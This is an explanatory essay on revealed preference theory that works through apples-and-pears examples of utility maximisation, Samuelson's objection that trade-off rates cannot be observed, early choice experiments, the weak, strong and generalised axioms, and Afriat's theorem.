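# Revealed preference and the verification of utility maximisation: what a person's choices can show about their values

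## What the theory of consumer choice says about one person

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that studies what people's purchases show about their preferences. Economists usually explain a purchase by saying that the buyer maximises utility, which means the buyer chose the option they ranked highest among those they could afford. Nobody can see the ranking, or see the buyer consult it. When someone buys ten apples and five pears, most of what economists would say about the purchase comes from the standard theory of the consumer rather than from anything an observer saw, so the theory has to come first.

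### Bundles, budgets and rankings

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, so ten apples and five pears make the bundle (10, 5). Suppose that apples cost 1 each, pears cost 2, and the buyer has 20 to spend. The budget set contains every bundle the buyer can afford, which means every pair of x apples and y pears for which x + 2y is at most 20. On a graph this is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 10). Its sloping edge is the budget line, where the buyer spends exactly 20. The steepness of the line is the ratio of the prices, since buying one more apple means giving up half a pear. Doubling both prices and the income would leave the triangle unchanged. The theory allows fractions of a good, which is more realistic for pears than for cars. In the undergraduate textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) acknowledge that this is odd but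 defend it as a convenient way to discuss trade-offs.

The budget set contains the bundles a person can afford, and a ranking of bundles describes what the person wants. Economists assume that the person can compare any two bundles, judging one better or both equally good, and that these comparisons are transitive. This means that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Bundles that the person finds equally good lie on the same indifference curve.

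A utility function assigns numbers to the ranking, with a higher number for a preferred bundle. If a person's ranking follows the product xy, the bundles (10, 5), (5, 10) and (25, 2) all get 50, so the person is indifferent between them. The bundle (8, 6) gets 48, so it ranks below them. The indifference curve through (10, 5) is y = 50/x, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

Economists call utility ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Vilfredo Pareto argued that conduct reveals only a scale of preferences, whereas earlier economists had thought utility could be measured given enough facts. Hicks and Allen (1934) rebuilt the theory around Pareto's point in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*. In their example, a person's successively better positions can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and the person's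 choices fit all three series equally well. Squaring xy likewise turns the 50 into 2,500 without changing any choice.

The rate at which a person would trade one good for another does not depend on the numbering. Hicks and Allen named this rate the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) and defined it as the quantity of one good that would just compensate for the loss of a marginal unit of the other. If the person at (10, 5) loses a tenth of an apple, they need 50/9.9 pears, or about 5.05, to get back to a utility of 50. So about a twentieth of a pear makes up for a tenth of an apple, or half a pear per apple. In general, small changes dx in apples and dy in pears change xy by y·dx + x·dy. Utility stays the same when this sum is zero, so the MRS is y/x. Squaring the utility function multiplies both terms by 2xy, which cancels and leaves the MRS unchanged. The MRS falls along the curve, from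 2 pears per apple at (5, 10) to 0.08 at (25, 2), because the more apples this person has, the fewer pears they would give up for another apple.

### The best affordable bundle

A person who always wants more of both goods spends the whole 20, since any bundle inside the triangle leaves money for more of each. Their best bundle is therefore on the budget line.

| Apples, pears | Cost | Utility (xy) | MRS, in pears per apple | Price of an apple, in pears |
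|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 20 | 32 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (8, 6) | 20 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (10, 5) | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (12, 4) | 20 | 48 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (16, 2) | 20 | 32 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

At (8, 6) the person would give up three quarters of a pear for another apple but has to give up only half a pear. Swapping one pear for two apples brings them to (10, 5) and raises utility from 48 to 50. At (12, 4) an apple is worth a third of a pear to this person, but its price would buy half a pear, so they do better to swap two apples for a pear, which also brings them to (10, 5). The proof in Osborne and Rubinstein generalises these swaps. If the MRS is below the price ratio, the person can give up a small amount of the first good, buy the second with the money and end up better off, so the original bundle was not the best. If the MRS is above the price ratio, the opposite swap makes them better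 off. The MRS therefore equals the price ratio at a best bundle containing some of each good. Economists call this the tangency condition, because on the graph the indifference curve just touches the budget line at that bundle.

Algebra gives the same answer. On the budget line, x = 20 − 2y, so utility is 20y − 2y². This equals 50 − 2(y − 5)², which is largest at five pears. At any prices and income, setting y/x equal to the price ratio means spending the same amount on each good, which here is 10 on apples and 10 on pears.

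The tangency condition applies when a person buys some of both goods. Someone who buys 20 apples and no pears has no pears left to swap, so even if they are maximising utility, the purchase shows only that their MRS is at least one half. The indifference curves must also bow towards the origin. Hicks and Allen warned that otherwise a person at the tangency could be at a minimum of satisfaction. For example, if someone likes having a lot of one good and ranks bundles by x² + y², the tangency at the same prices is at (4, 8). This is the worst bundle on the budget line, with a utility of 80, compared with 400 for 20 apples.

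### What the observer has and what the theory adds

The observer in the shop can write down two prices, 1 and 2, and two quantities, 10 and 5. A data set in this field is a list of such entries, each giving a bundle and the prevailing prices on one occasion (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the results gives the amount spent, 20. The observer may not know the buyer's income, since the buyer could have walked in with 30 and kept 10.

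A list of prices and purchases does not show the buyer's indifference curve or marginal rate of substitution (MRS), or whether the buyer is maximising utility. An economist who reports that this buyer's MRS is one half has calculated the ratio of the shop's prices and assumed that the buyer was at a tangency, where the MRS equals that ratio. Without that assumption, one half is only the price ratio. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that a person's utility and trade-off rates cannot be observed.

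"The buyer maximises utility" can be a claim about a mental process, in which the buyer has a ranking, looks over the affordable bundles and picks the top one. It can also be a claim that the purchases are the ones such a person would have made, whatever the buyer was thinking. Osborne and Rubinstein grant that people seldom maximise consciously and rest the theory on the claim about purchases, so an economist may treat people as maximisers as long as their behaviour fits that description. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar case in 1953 using the example of an expert billiard player (reprinted in the online magazine Evonomics). Friedman argued that the player does not work through the geometry, but would not be an expert without some way of arriving at much the same shots as the calculations would give.

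The apples and pears example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose the buyer has never compared bundles and simply spends half the money on each fruit. That rule also gives (10, 5), and Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it leads to the same choices as maximising xy at all prices and incomes. The difference is clearer in another of their examples, where an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. She never looks for the best candidate, but whoever she interviews, she hires the one who comes highest in a ranking that lists the satisfactory candidates in alphabetical order, followed by the unsatisfactory ones in reverse alphabetical order. That ranking places an adequate candidate named Adams above a brilliant one named Young.

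In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish a person's mental preferences, which are their actual attitudes to the options, from their behavioural preferences, which are the ranking that fits their choices. They imagine someone who consistently chooses whatever makes them least happy. A ranking fits these choices, but it is the reverse of the person's mental ranking. Anyone trying to learn human values from behaviour has to infer the mental ranking from the behavioural one, and a close fit to the choices does not show whether the two agree.

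### Verifying, falsifying and identifying

Verifying a claim means showing that it is true, falsifying it means showing that it is false, and identifying an explanation means singling it out from the others that fit the same data. A record of purchases may be enough for one of these tasks but useless for another.

The claim that a person maximises utility can be tested only if it rules out some choices. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function, which gives every bundle the same number, fits any purchases, because every choice is a best choice for a person indifferent between all bundles. So suppose that the person prefers more to less. A single purchase of 10 apples and 5 pears, written (10, 5), still cannot refute the claim, because many rankings put that bundle at the top of its budget set. Two purchases can be enough. On Monday, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and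 the buyer takes (10, 5) for 20. On Tuesday, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the buyer takes (12, 1) for 25. On Monday (12, 1) would have left 6 to spare, enough for a bundle with more of both fruits, so the buyer must have ranked (10, 5) strictly above (12, 1). But on Tuesday the buyer chose (12, 1) when (10, 5) also cost 25, so (12, 1) must be at least as good. No utility function that rises with the quantities can satisfy both conditions. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of comparisons of any length.

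Even this refutation holds only if the buyer's preferences were the same on both days and did not depend on price, and the record shows neither. According to Osborne and Rubinstein, the model has a hidden assumption that prices carry no information about quality. A buyer who thinks expensive apples are better might sensibly buy more of them on Tuesday.

Suppose instead that the buyer purchases 6.25 apples and 12.5 pears on Tuesday. Maximising xy accounts for both days' purchases, so the observer has verified that some increasing utility function fits them. Wednesday's purchase could still refute the claim that the buyer will go on choosing in the same way. No amount of shopping data can verify that the buyer was comparing bundles, because a buyer who simply spends half the budget on each fruit would buy the same things as one who maximises xy, on any day and at any prices.

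Identifying a person's ranking is harder than finding one that fits their choices. Three people with different preferences could each have bought (10, 5) on Monday. The first maximises xy. The second wants two apples with every pear and has no use for a surplus of either. The third treats a pear as a perfect substitute for two apples, maximises x + 2y, and finds every bundle on Monday's budget line equally good. The purchase therefore does not even establish that the buyer's MRS at (10, 5) is one half. For the first person it is one half at this bundle but changes along the indifference curve, and for the third it is one half everywhere. The second has no single MRS at (10, 5), because their indifference curve has a corner there.

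Choices at new prices can help distinguish these preferences. Suppose both fruits cost 2 and each person has 20 to spend. The maximiser of xy now buys (5, 5), the person who wants fixed proportions buys 6⅔ apples and 3⅓ pears, and the one who counts x + 2y buys ten pears and no apples. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, an economist who knows a person's demand at every combination of prices and income can recover the preferences behind it, provided the demand meets the conditions for maximising behaviour. No shop record is that complete, and even a much fuller one would fail to distinguish some rankings. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer who spends everything on whichever good is cheaper. Whenever the prices differ, a person would do this whether they ranked bundles by x + y, by the larger of x and y, or by x² + y². Yet someone who goes by x + y would prefer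 five of each fruit to eight apples and no pears, while a person with either of the other rankings would prefer the eight apples.

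## The argument that a person's utility and trade-off rates cannot be observed

Hicks and Allen introduced the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) because Pareto's argument had left economists with only the order of a person's preferences. They examined each concept in consumer theory and tried to replace those that depended on which numbers an economist assigned to the ranking.

### Replacing utility with trade-off rates

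Marginal utility is the extra utility from a little more of one good. It changes with the numbering, but the ratio of two goods' marginal utilities, called the marginal rate of substitution (MRS), stays the same. Hicks and Allen gave the ratio this new name partly because they feared that economists who called it a ratio of marginal utilities would soon start discussing a single marginal utility on its own.

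The usual definition of complementary goods had the same fault. Pareto and Francis Edgeworth had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. But the numberings xy, the logarithm of xy, and −1/(xy) all rank bundles in the same order and classify apples and pears differently. With xy, more pears raise the marginal utility of apples, so the fruits are complementary. With the logarithm, pears don't affect the marginal utility of apples, so the fruits are neither. With −1/(xy), more pears lower it, so the fruits are competitive.

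Hicks and Allen also replaced the principle of diminishing marginal utility with the assumption that the MRS falls as a person takes apples in place of pears. They measured how fast it falls by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the proportion of the two goods divided by the percentage change in the MRS, along one indifference curve. The elasticity is 1 for someone who ranks bundles by xy, because the MRS is then the proportion y/x itself. It is zero for someone who wants the goods in fixed proportions and infinite for someone who treats them as perfect substitutes. Hicks and Allen admitted that their principle was a serious assumption to make about every bundle, but meant to keep it until significant facts contradicted it. All these definitions refer to the amount of one good that would just compensate a person for losing some of the other, and a record of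 purchases does not contain these amounts.

### Samuelson's objection

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson extended the criticism of utility to the marginal rate of substitution (MRS). He described how economists had dropped one unnecessary assumption after another, including the measurability of utility, and wrote that their criticism, if applied consistently, "turns back on itself and cuts deeply". Economists do not claim to know by introspection how utility behaves, so many people will argue that they cannot know how ratios of marginal utilities behave either. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe the new assumption about the MRS, except that it leads to plausible demand in the market. It is circular to support the assumption with purchases and then use it to explain the same purchases, and many people would not accept introspection as evidence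 for it.

Samuelson's objection is that nobody has observed the MRS, whereas Pareto's difficulty was that many numberings fit the same conduct. All of those numberings give the same MRS, so an economist facing only Pareto's difficulty might still know the MRS without knowing amounts of utility.

In a shop where an apple costs half as much as a pear, the objection becomes an argument in five steps:

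1. The observer sees the price ratio, which is half a pear per apple.
2. The observer does not see the shopper's MRS.
3. There is a reason to expect the MRS to equal the price ratio only if the shopper maximises utility.
4. So an observer who takes one half to be the shopper's MRS has already assumed that the shopper maximises utility.
5. So the observer cannot use that MRS to check whether the shopper maximises utility.

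Suppose a careless shopper ranks bundles of x apples and y pears by xy. Apples cost 1, pears cost 2, and the shopper spends 20 on 12 apples and 4 pears. Their marginal rate of substitution (MRS) at that bundle is one third, and they would have preferred 10 apples and 5 pears, which they could also afford. An economist who infers the MRS from the prices will get one half, which matches the price ratio, and conclude that the shopper chose the best affordable bundle. The economist would reach the same conclusion about any other bundle on the budget line, so this check cannot show whether the shopper maximised utility.

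The argument depends on step 2. If the observer could learn the MRS another way, they could compare it with the price ratio, and the two might differ. The argument also concerns only the MRS. An observer can test for maximising without measuring an MRS, by checking whether a person's purchases at different prices conflict with each other under the consistency axioms of revealed preference theory.

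### Four shoppers with the same basket

Suppose four shoppers each have 20 to spend on Monday, and each buys ten apples and five pears. The maximiser compares the affordable bundles and picks the one with the largest xy, the number of apples times the number of pears. The half-and-half shopper always spends half the money on each fruit. The repeater buys last week's basket again. The random shopper draws a number to set the share of money spent on apples, and on Monday happens to draw one half. An economist who assumes that all four are maximising will infer an MRS of one half for each of them. Only the maximiser's way of choosing gives any reason to believe that figure. The repeater, for example, may have grown tired of pears months ago and so have a different MRS.

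| Shopper | Monday: apples 1, pears 2, budget 20 | Tuesday: apples 2, pears 1, budget 25 | Wednesday: apples 1, pears 2, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of xy | (10, 5) | (6.25, 12.5) | (15, 7.5) |
| Half-and-half shopper | (10, 5) | (6.25, 12.5) | (15, 7.5) |
| Repeater | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (10, 5), with 10 left over |
| Random shopper | (10, 5) | Any bundle costing 25 | Any bundle costing 30 |

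The half-and-half shopper makes the same purchases as the maximiser on all three days and would do so on any other day, because maximising xy means spending half the budget on each fruit at every price and income. No record of purchases, however long, could distinguish the two. An observer would need other evidence, such as experiments on the rules of thumb people use.

The repeater's choice first differs from the maximiser's on Tuesday, when (10, 5) gives a product of 50 and the maximiser's bundle gives about 78. This shows only that the repeater is not maximising xy, because a person who wants two apples with every pear would also buy (10, 5) on both days. On Wednesday that person would buy (15, 7.5), whereas the repeater buys the usual basket and keeps the other 10. An economist could still suppose that the repeater has a better use for the money.

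Over repeated visits, the random shopper's choices will differ from the maximiser's even if prices never change. If every share of spending is equally likely, the chance of spending between 45% and 55% on apples is one in ten on each visit, and one in ten billion on ten visits in a row. More purchases can therefore show that a shopper is choosing at random, and sometimes that they are choosing by habit.

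### The charge of circularity

Samuelson also wrote that once economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, they could use it to explain behaviour only in a circular way. In 1962 the economist Joan Robinson called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". She complained that economists define utility as the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and then take the fact that people want to buy the goods as proof that the goods have utility.

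The worry was older than either of them. In 1892 the economist Irving Fisher tried to keep psychology out of economics by assuming only that each individual acts as he desires. Wong's critical study *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006, first published in 1978) cites Sweezy's 1934 reply that this assumption amounts to saying that "each individual acts as he acts".

The charge is fair against an economist who explains Monday's purchase by saying that (10, 5) had the highest utility, when the purchase is the only evidence for this. It is less fair against an economist who finds that the utility function xy fits a month of purchases and uses it to predict next week's purchases, because that prediction can fail. The prediction does, however, also assume that the shopper's tastes stay the same.

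The philosopher Olaf Müller examined a subtler version of the charge in *Autodetermination in Microeconomics* (2004). He considered tea drinkers who buy less Yunnan tea when its price falls, because they can then afford Darjeeling more often. Economists call a good like this a Giffen good, and they explain such cases by dividing the effect of the price change into two parts. One part comes from the drinker being better off, and the other from Yunnan being cheaper relative to other goods. A critic might object that an economist cannot work out the first part without already knowing how the drinker responds to prices, which is what the economist wanted to explain. Müller rejected this objection because an economist can vary the drinker's income while leaving prices alone.

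He considered the other part an insurmountable obstacle. To calculate it, the economist must know what the drinker would buy at the new price with just enough money to reach the old level of utility, and nobody can measure that level. Suppose, similarly, that a shopper buys 10 apples at 1 each and 5 pears at 2 each, and the price of an apple then rises to 4. The amount of money the shopper now needs to be as well off as before depends on their preferences. Someone who ranks baskets by the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears needs 40, which buys 5 apples and 10 pears. Someone who wants two apples with every pear needs 50, to buy the same basket again. Someone who values a pear as much as two apples needs only the original 20, which buys 10 pears, a basket they consider as good as the old one. All three could have made the original purchase, so the economist cannot calculate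 the compensation from it. A fuller record of demand would help only if the economist assumed that the shopper was maximising utility.

Müller nevertheless concluded that the theory as a whole has testable consequences and that they are false. If he is right, the theory is mistaken but not empty, and Robinson's charge applies only to individual explanations within it.

### Asking people and offering them trades

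An economist could escape the five-step argument by measuring the MRS without using prices. Pareto imagined offering a person two bundles and adjusting one until the person could no longer choose between them. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati 2004) identifies a similar study, run by the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone in 1930, as the first real experiment of this kind. Thurstone gave one woman a starting bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, and asked her to compare it with more than 200 other combinations. He then drew an indifference curve between the combinations she preferred to the starting bundle and those she liked less, discounting some answers that did not fit a regular curve. He did the same for hats and overcoats. From both sets of answers he predicted her trade-offs between shoes and overcoats, and the predictions agreed quite well with what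 she said.

That agreement is some evidence that her answers came from a stable ranking, since the predictions could have failed. But the woman never received any hats, and W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that answers about imaginary bundles do not show how a person would choose between real ones. They also doubted that real bundles would solve the problem. They imagined offering a child combinations of candy and ice cream, which the child would have to eat. The experimenter would need to repeat the offers day after day, and the child's tastes would change before there were enough answers to draw a curve.

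Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to avoid this delay in 1951 by asking many people a few questions each. They had 67 sociology students rank combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon, and merged the rankings into one indifference map. This works only if the students have the same tastes, but Moscati points out that some of them ranked identical combinations differently. He also doubts that the students had to eat what they chose. Even a perfect map would give an MRS for the class, which might be quite different from an individual student's.

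Direct questions also presuppose that the person has a ranking to report. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was the most intelligent, y the most beautiful and z the richest. Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and no utility function fits such answers. No student's choices formed a circle in the opposite direction. Some would have if students had been guessing between partners they liked equally, which they might have done because May did not let them say that they were indifferent. May explained the circles by suggesting that the 17 students picked whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities.

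An observer could instead offer a shopper small swaps and see which ones they accept. Someone who has 10 apples and 5 pears and ranks bundles by xy will trade away an apple for anything above 0.56 of a pear and will give at most 0.45 of a pear for another apple, so the observer can conclude that their MRS is between 0.45 and 0.56. Swaps of a tenth of an apple would narrow the range to between 0.495 and 0.505, provided the shopper cares about such small differences.

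This method answers step 2 of the argument because the observer infers the MRS without using the shop's prices. If the careless shopper with 12 apples and 4 pears accepts swaps that imply an MRS of about a third, the observer can see that the MRS differs from the price ratio and that the shopper missed a better bundle. But the observer has to assume that the shopper accepts a swap exactly when it makes them better off. This again assumes that the shopper maximises, though over two bundles instead of a whole budget set. Someone who doubts only that shoppers can find the best of many bundles may accept that assumption, but someone who doubts that people's choices reflect what they want will find it no more convincing than before, since the shopper might accept swaps out of politeness or refuse them out of attachment to the fruit in the bag.

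The shopper must also be unable to trade at the shop's prices afterwards. Otherwise, a shopper who wants the most fruit for their money will accept any offer above half a pear per apple, whatever their tastes, because they can exchange the pears for more apples than they gave up. The observer would then measure the price ratio again instead of the shopper's own trade-off rate.

### Samuelson's changing aims

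Samuelson himself responded in 1938 by dropping utility and the MRS and building a theory of demand on the condition that a person's purchases must be consistent with one another. He wanted to derive the main results of demand theory without utility or any other unobservable concept. Wong argued that Samuelson later gave the theory two other purposes that conflict with this one. By 1948 he was using it to construct a person's indifference map from their purchases, and claimed to have found "operationally meaningful foundations" for the study of consumers (quoted in Vienneau 2009, *Samuelson's Revealed Preference*). In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that a revised version of the theory was logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory. Samuelson welcomed the proof as the completion of his programme, which he now described as finding everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand.

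Wong replied that an economist who objects to indifference curves has no reason to construct one, and that the attempt presupposes a theory based on preferences. He also asked how two theories could be logically equivalent if one was about observable things and the other was not. One answer is that Houthakker's proof concerns only purchases. Two theories can allow the same purchases even if one also includes a claim about the shopper's mind, just as the maximiser and the half-and-half shopper fill identical baskets. But if that is all the proof shows, it does not answer the 1938 objection, because an economist still cannot observe the trade-offs a shopper has in mind.

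Historians disagree about whether Samuelson changed his mind. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson had come to advocate ordinal utility by about the middle of 1938, and that it is misleading to portray him as a young man who wanted to rid economics of the concept. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats revealed preference as a broad framework containing several theories, so a change of aim between papers need not be a contradiction within one theory. Wong's criticism extends beyond Samuelson. He thought the weakness lay in the problems revealed-preference theorists had set themselves, and that later and better proofs, including Sydney Afriat's in 1967, would not remove it.

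## The revealed-preference reply: testing choices for consistency

Economists who use revealed preference theory accept that nobody can see a shopper maximise utility, but they reply that nobody needs to. Some combinations of purchases are impossible for a shopper who maximises utility, whatever their tastes, and an observer with a list of prices and quantities can check whether the shopper ever made one. The check does not use the shopper's marginal rate of substitution (MRS), so it avoids the circularity of inferring the MRS from prices. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the approach as finding out what economists can learn by combining theory with what they can observe.

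Suppose that apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 on Monday, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears, written (2, 4). On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the shopper buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10. On Monday the shopper chose (2, 4) even though (4, 2) would have cost only 8, leaving 2 for more fruit. On Tuesday the shopper chose (4, 2) even though (2, 4) would have cost only 8. A person who maximises utility and always wants more fruit would have to rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2) because of Monday's choice and strictly below it because of Tuesday's, which is impossible.

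This conclusion assumes that the shopper's tastes did not change and that the 2 left over could have bought something worth having. If a shop sells only whole fruit, a little spare money may be useless, and a cheaper bundle may be no worse than the one the shopper chose. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a maximiser can fail the consistency test when every good comes in whole units. The problem disappears if the shopper can also buy at least one divisible good, even one that the observer does not record.

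### The weak and strong axioms

Bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if the shopper bought A when B was affordable. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, from 1938, if A is revealed preferred to a different bundle B, then B is never revealed preferred to A. The purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2) violate this axiom. In 1948 Samuelson compared the shopper to a guinea pig whose market behaviour reveals a pattern of preferences, "if there is such a consistent pattern".

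The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it misses some contradictions. Suppose a shopper buys two pieces of fruit on each of three days, choosing from apples, pears and plums. The table shows what each pair of fruits would have cost on each day.

| Prices of an apple, a pear and a plum | Apple and plum | Apple and pear | Pear and plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 1, 2, 3 | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
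| Tuesday: 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| Wednesday: 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper bought an apple and a plum when an apple and a pear would have cost less, so they must prefer the apple and plum. Tuesday's purchase likewise shows that they prefer an apple and a pear to a pear and a plum, and Wednesday's shows that they prefer a pear and a plum to an apple and a plum. The three preferences form a circle, so no utility function fits them. Yet no two of the purchases contradict each other. On Tuesday, for example, the shopper did not spend enough to buy Monday's bundle, so Tuesday's purchase does not show that they prefer Tuesday's bundle to Monday's.

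In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids circles of any length. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) notes that the weak axiom is enough when there are only two goods, because forbidding longer circles then rules out nothing more. With more goods, a demand function can satisfy the weak axiom but violate the strong one, and *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom, 1976) showed that there are infinitely many such functions.

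They traced the difference to how purchases respond to prices when an economist adjusts the shopper's income to offset each price change. Under the strong axiom, a small rise in the price of pears must then change the quantity of apples bought by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of apples changes the quantity of pears bought. The weak axiom does not require this symmetry.

### From complete demand to a list of purchases

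Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could observe a person's entire demand function, meaning what the person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Any actual observer has only a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what an economist could conclude from such a list. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit him with this more realistic version.

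Afriat also relaxed the strong axiom slightly, to allow for ties. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, a shopper who values a pear exactly as much as two apples is indifferent between (10, 5) and (8, 6), and might buy the first one week and the second the next. These choices violate both the weak and strong axioms, because each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, even though the shopper is maximising x + 2y both times. Afriat's condition forbids a circle only if at least one bundle in it was strictly cheaper than the one the shopper bought instead. He called this cyclical consistency, and Hal Varian later renamed it the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

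The precise statement of GARP uses p_i for the prices on shopping trip i and x_i for the bundle the shopper bought on that trip. The expression p_i·x_j is what bundle x_j would have cost on trip i, which is the sum of each price multiplied by the matching quantity.

- Bundle x_i is directly revealed preferred to x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i, so that x_j cost no more than the bundle the shopper bought. The preference is strict if x_j cost less.
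- Bundle x_i is revealed preferred to x_j if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x_i to x_j.
- The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever x_i is revealed preferred to x_j, x_j is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_i.

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) turned this into a practical method for testing whether purchases are consistent, recovering preferences and forecasting demand, without assuming a particular formula for utility. The test uses only prices and quantities. A computer calculates what every bundle would have cost on every trip, as in the table of fruit prices. It then links the comparisons into chains and checks whether a strict comparison closes any chain into a circle.

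### Afriat's theorem

A person who maximises an increasing utility function will always satisfy GARP, because a circle with a strict step in it would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them, so no further test of the same purchases could rule out maximisation.

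The theorem states that the following are equivalent:

1. Some utility function rationalises the purchases, meaning that each bundle was at least as good as everything else the shopper could have bought for the same money. The function must be locally non-satiated, so that every bundle has a better one close by. This excludes the constant function, which would fit any purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
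3. There are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i, one of each for every trip, that satisfy **U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j)** for every pair of trips i and j.
4. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

In the third statement, U_i is the utility of the bundle from trip i, and λ_j is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought on trip j. p_j·(x_i − x_j) is how much more x_i would have cost than x_j on trip j. The utility gained by switching from x_j to x_i can therefore be at most this extra cost multiplied by λ_j. Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequality from diminishing returns. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and at the best affordable bundle the tangent's slope for each good is λ times the good's price.

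The inequalities are useful because anyone who has numbers that satisfy them can write down a utility function at once. For any bundle x, and for each trip j, calculate U_j + λ_j p_j·(x − x_j), and let the utility of x be the smallest of the results. This function fits every purchase, for two reasons:

- The utility of the purchased bundle x_i is exactly U_i. The formula for trip i gives U_i, because x_i costs nothing extra compared with itself, and by the inequalities no other trip's formula gives less.
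- No bundle that the shopper could have afforded on trip i has a utility above U_i. Such a bundle costs no more than x_i, so the formula for trip i gives at most U_i, and the smallest of the results cannot be higher.

The function rises with every quantity because the prices and the λs are positive. It is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions.

The remaining step is to show that purchases satisfying GARP always have such numbers. Dziewulski and colleagues give a full proof, but it is simpler when no other bundle cost exactly the same as the purchased one on any trip. Sákovics (2013), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, notes that the economist can then order the purchases and choose the numbers one trip at a time. GARP lets the economist list the purchases so that, on each trip, every bundle higher on the list cost more than the one purchased. The purchase at the top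 can have any U and any positive λ. For each purchase below it, the economist first picks a U low enough to respect the limits set by the purchases above, then a λ large enough for the higher bundles' utilities to respect the limit that this trip sets on them. Such a λ always exists because every higher bundle cost more on that trip.

No numbers satisfy the inequalities for the contradictory purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2). Each time, the bundle the shopper didn't buy would have cost 2 less than the one they bought, so the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

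According to the theorem, purchases that fit any locally non-satiated utility function also fit a concave one, so a record of this kind can never show that a person's utility is not concave. For example, someone who ranks bundles by x² + y² spends everything on the cheaper fruit, which also maximises the concave function x + y.

### A pair of purchases that passes

Now suppose the shopper buys (6, 2) on Monday, when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and (1, 4) on Tuesday, when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. Monday's purchase cost 10, and (1, 4) would have cost 9, so (6, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 4). Tuesday's purchase cost 6, and (6, 2) would have cost 14, so Tuesday's choice does not conflict with Monday's, and the purchases satisfy GARP.

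With Monday as trip 1 and Tuesday as trip 2, the inequalities are:

- U₁ ≤ U₂ + 8λ₂, because (6, 2) would have cost 8 more than (1, 4) on Tuesday
- U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁, because (1, 4) would have cost 1 less than (6, 2) on Monday

Setting U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0 and both λs to 1 turns these into 1 ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ 0, which are both true. Monday's formula is then 1 + (x + 2y − 10), and Tuesday's is 0 + (2x + y − 6), so the utility function is:

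**U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 9 and 2x + y − 6**

At (6, 2) the two expressions are 1 and 8, so the utility is 1. Any bundle that costs at most 10 on Monday has x + 2y ≤ 10, so its utility cannot exceed 1. At (1, 4) both expressions are 0, and any bundle that costs at most 6 on Tuesday has 2x + y ≤ 6, so its utility cannot exceed 0. According to this function, the shopper therefore bought a best affordable bundle on both days. On Monday many other bundles were equally good. For example, (10, 0) and (4, 3) also cost 10 and have a utility of 1, so the function does not explain why the shopper chose (6, 2) over them.

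Both λs can be 1 in this example, but some purchases that satisfy GARP need different λs on different days. Sákovics describes a consumer who buys B when A costs 1 and B costs 3, then buys A after the price of B has fallen to 2. These choices satisfy GARP, because the consumer may have had less than 2 to spend the second time. The inequalities then hold only if money is worth at least twice as much to the consumer the second time.

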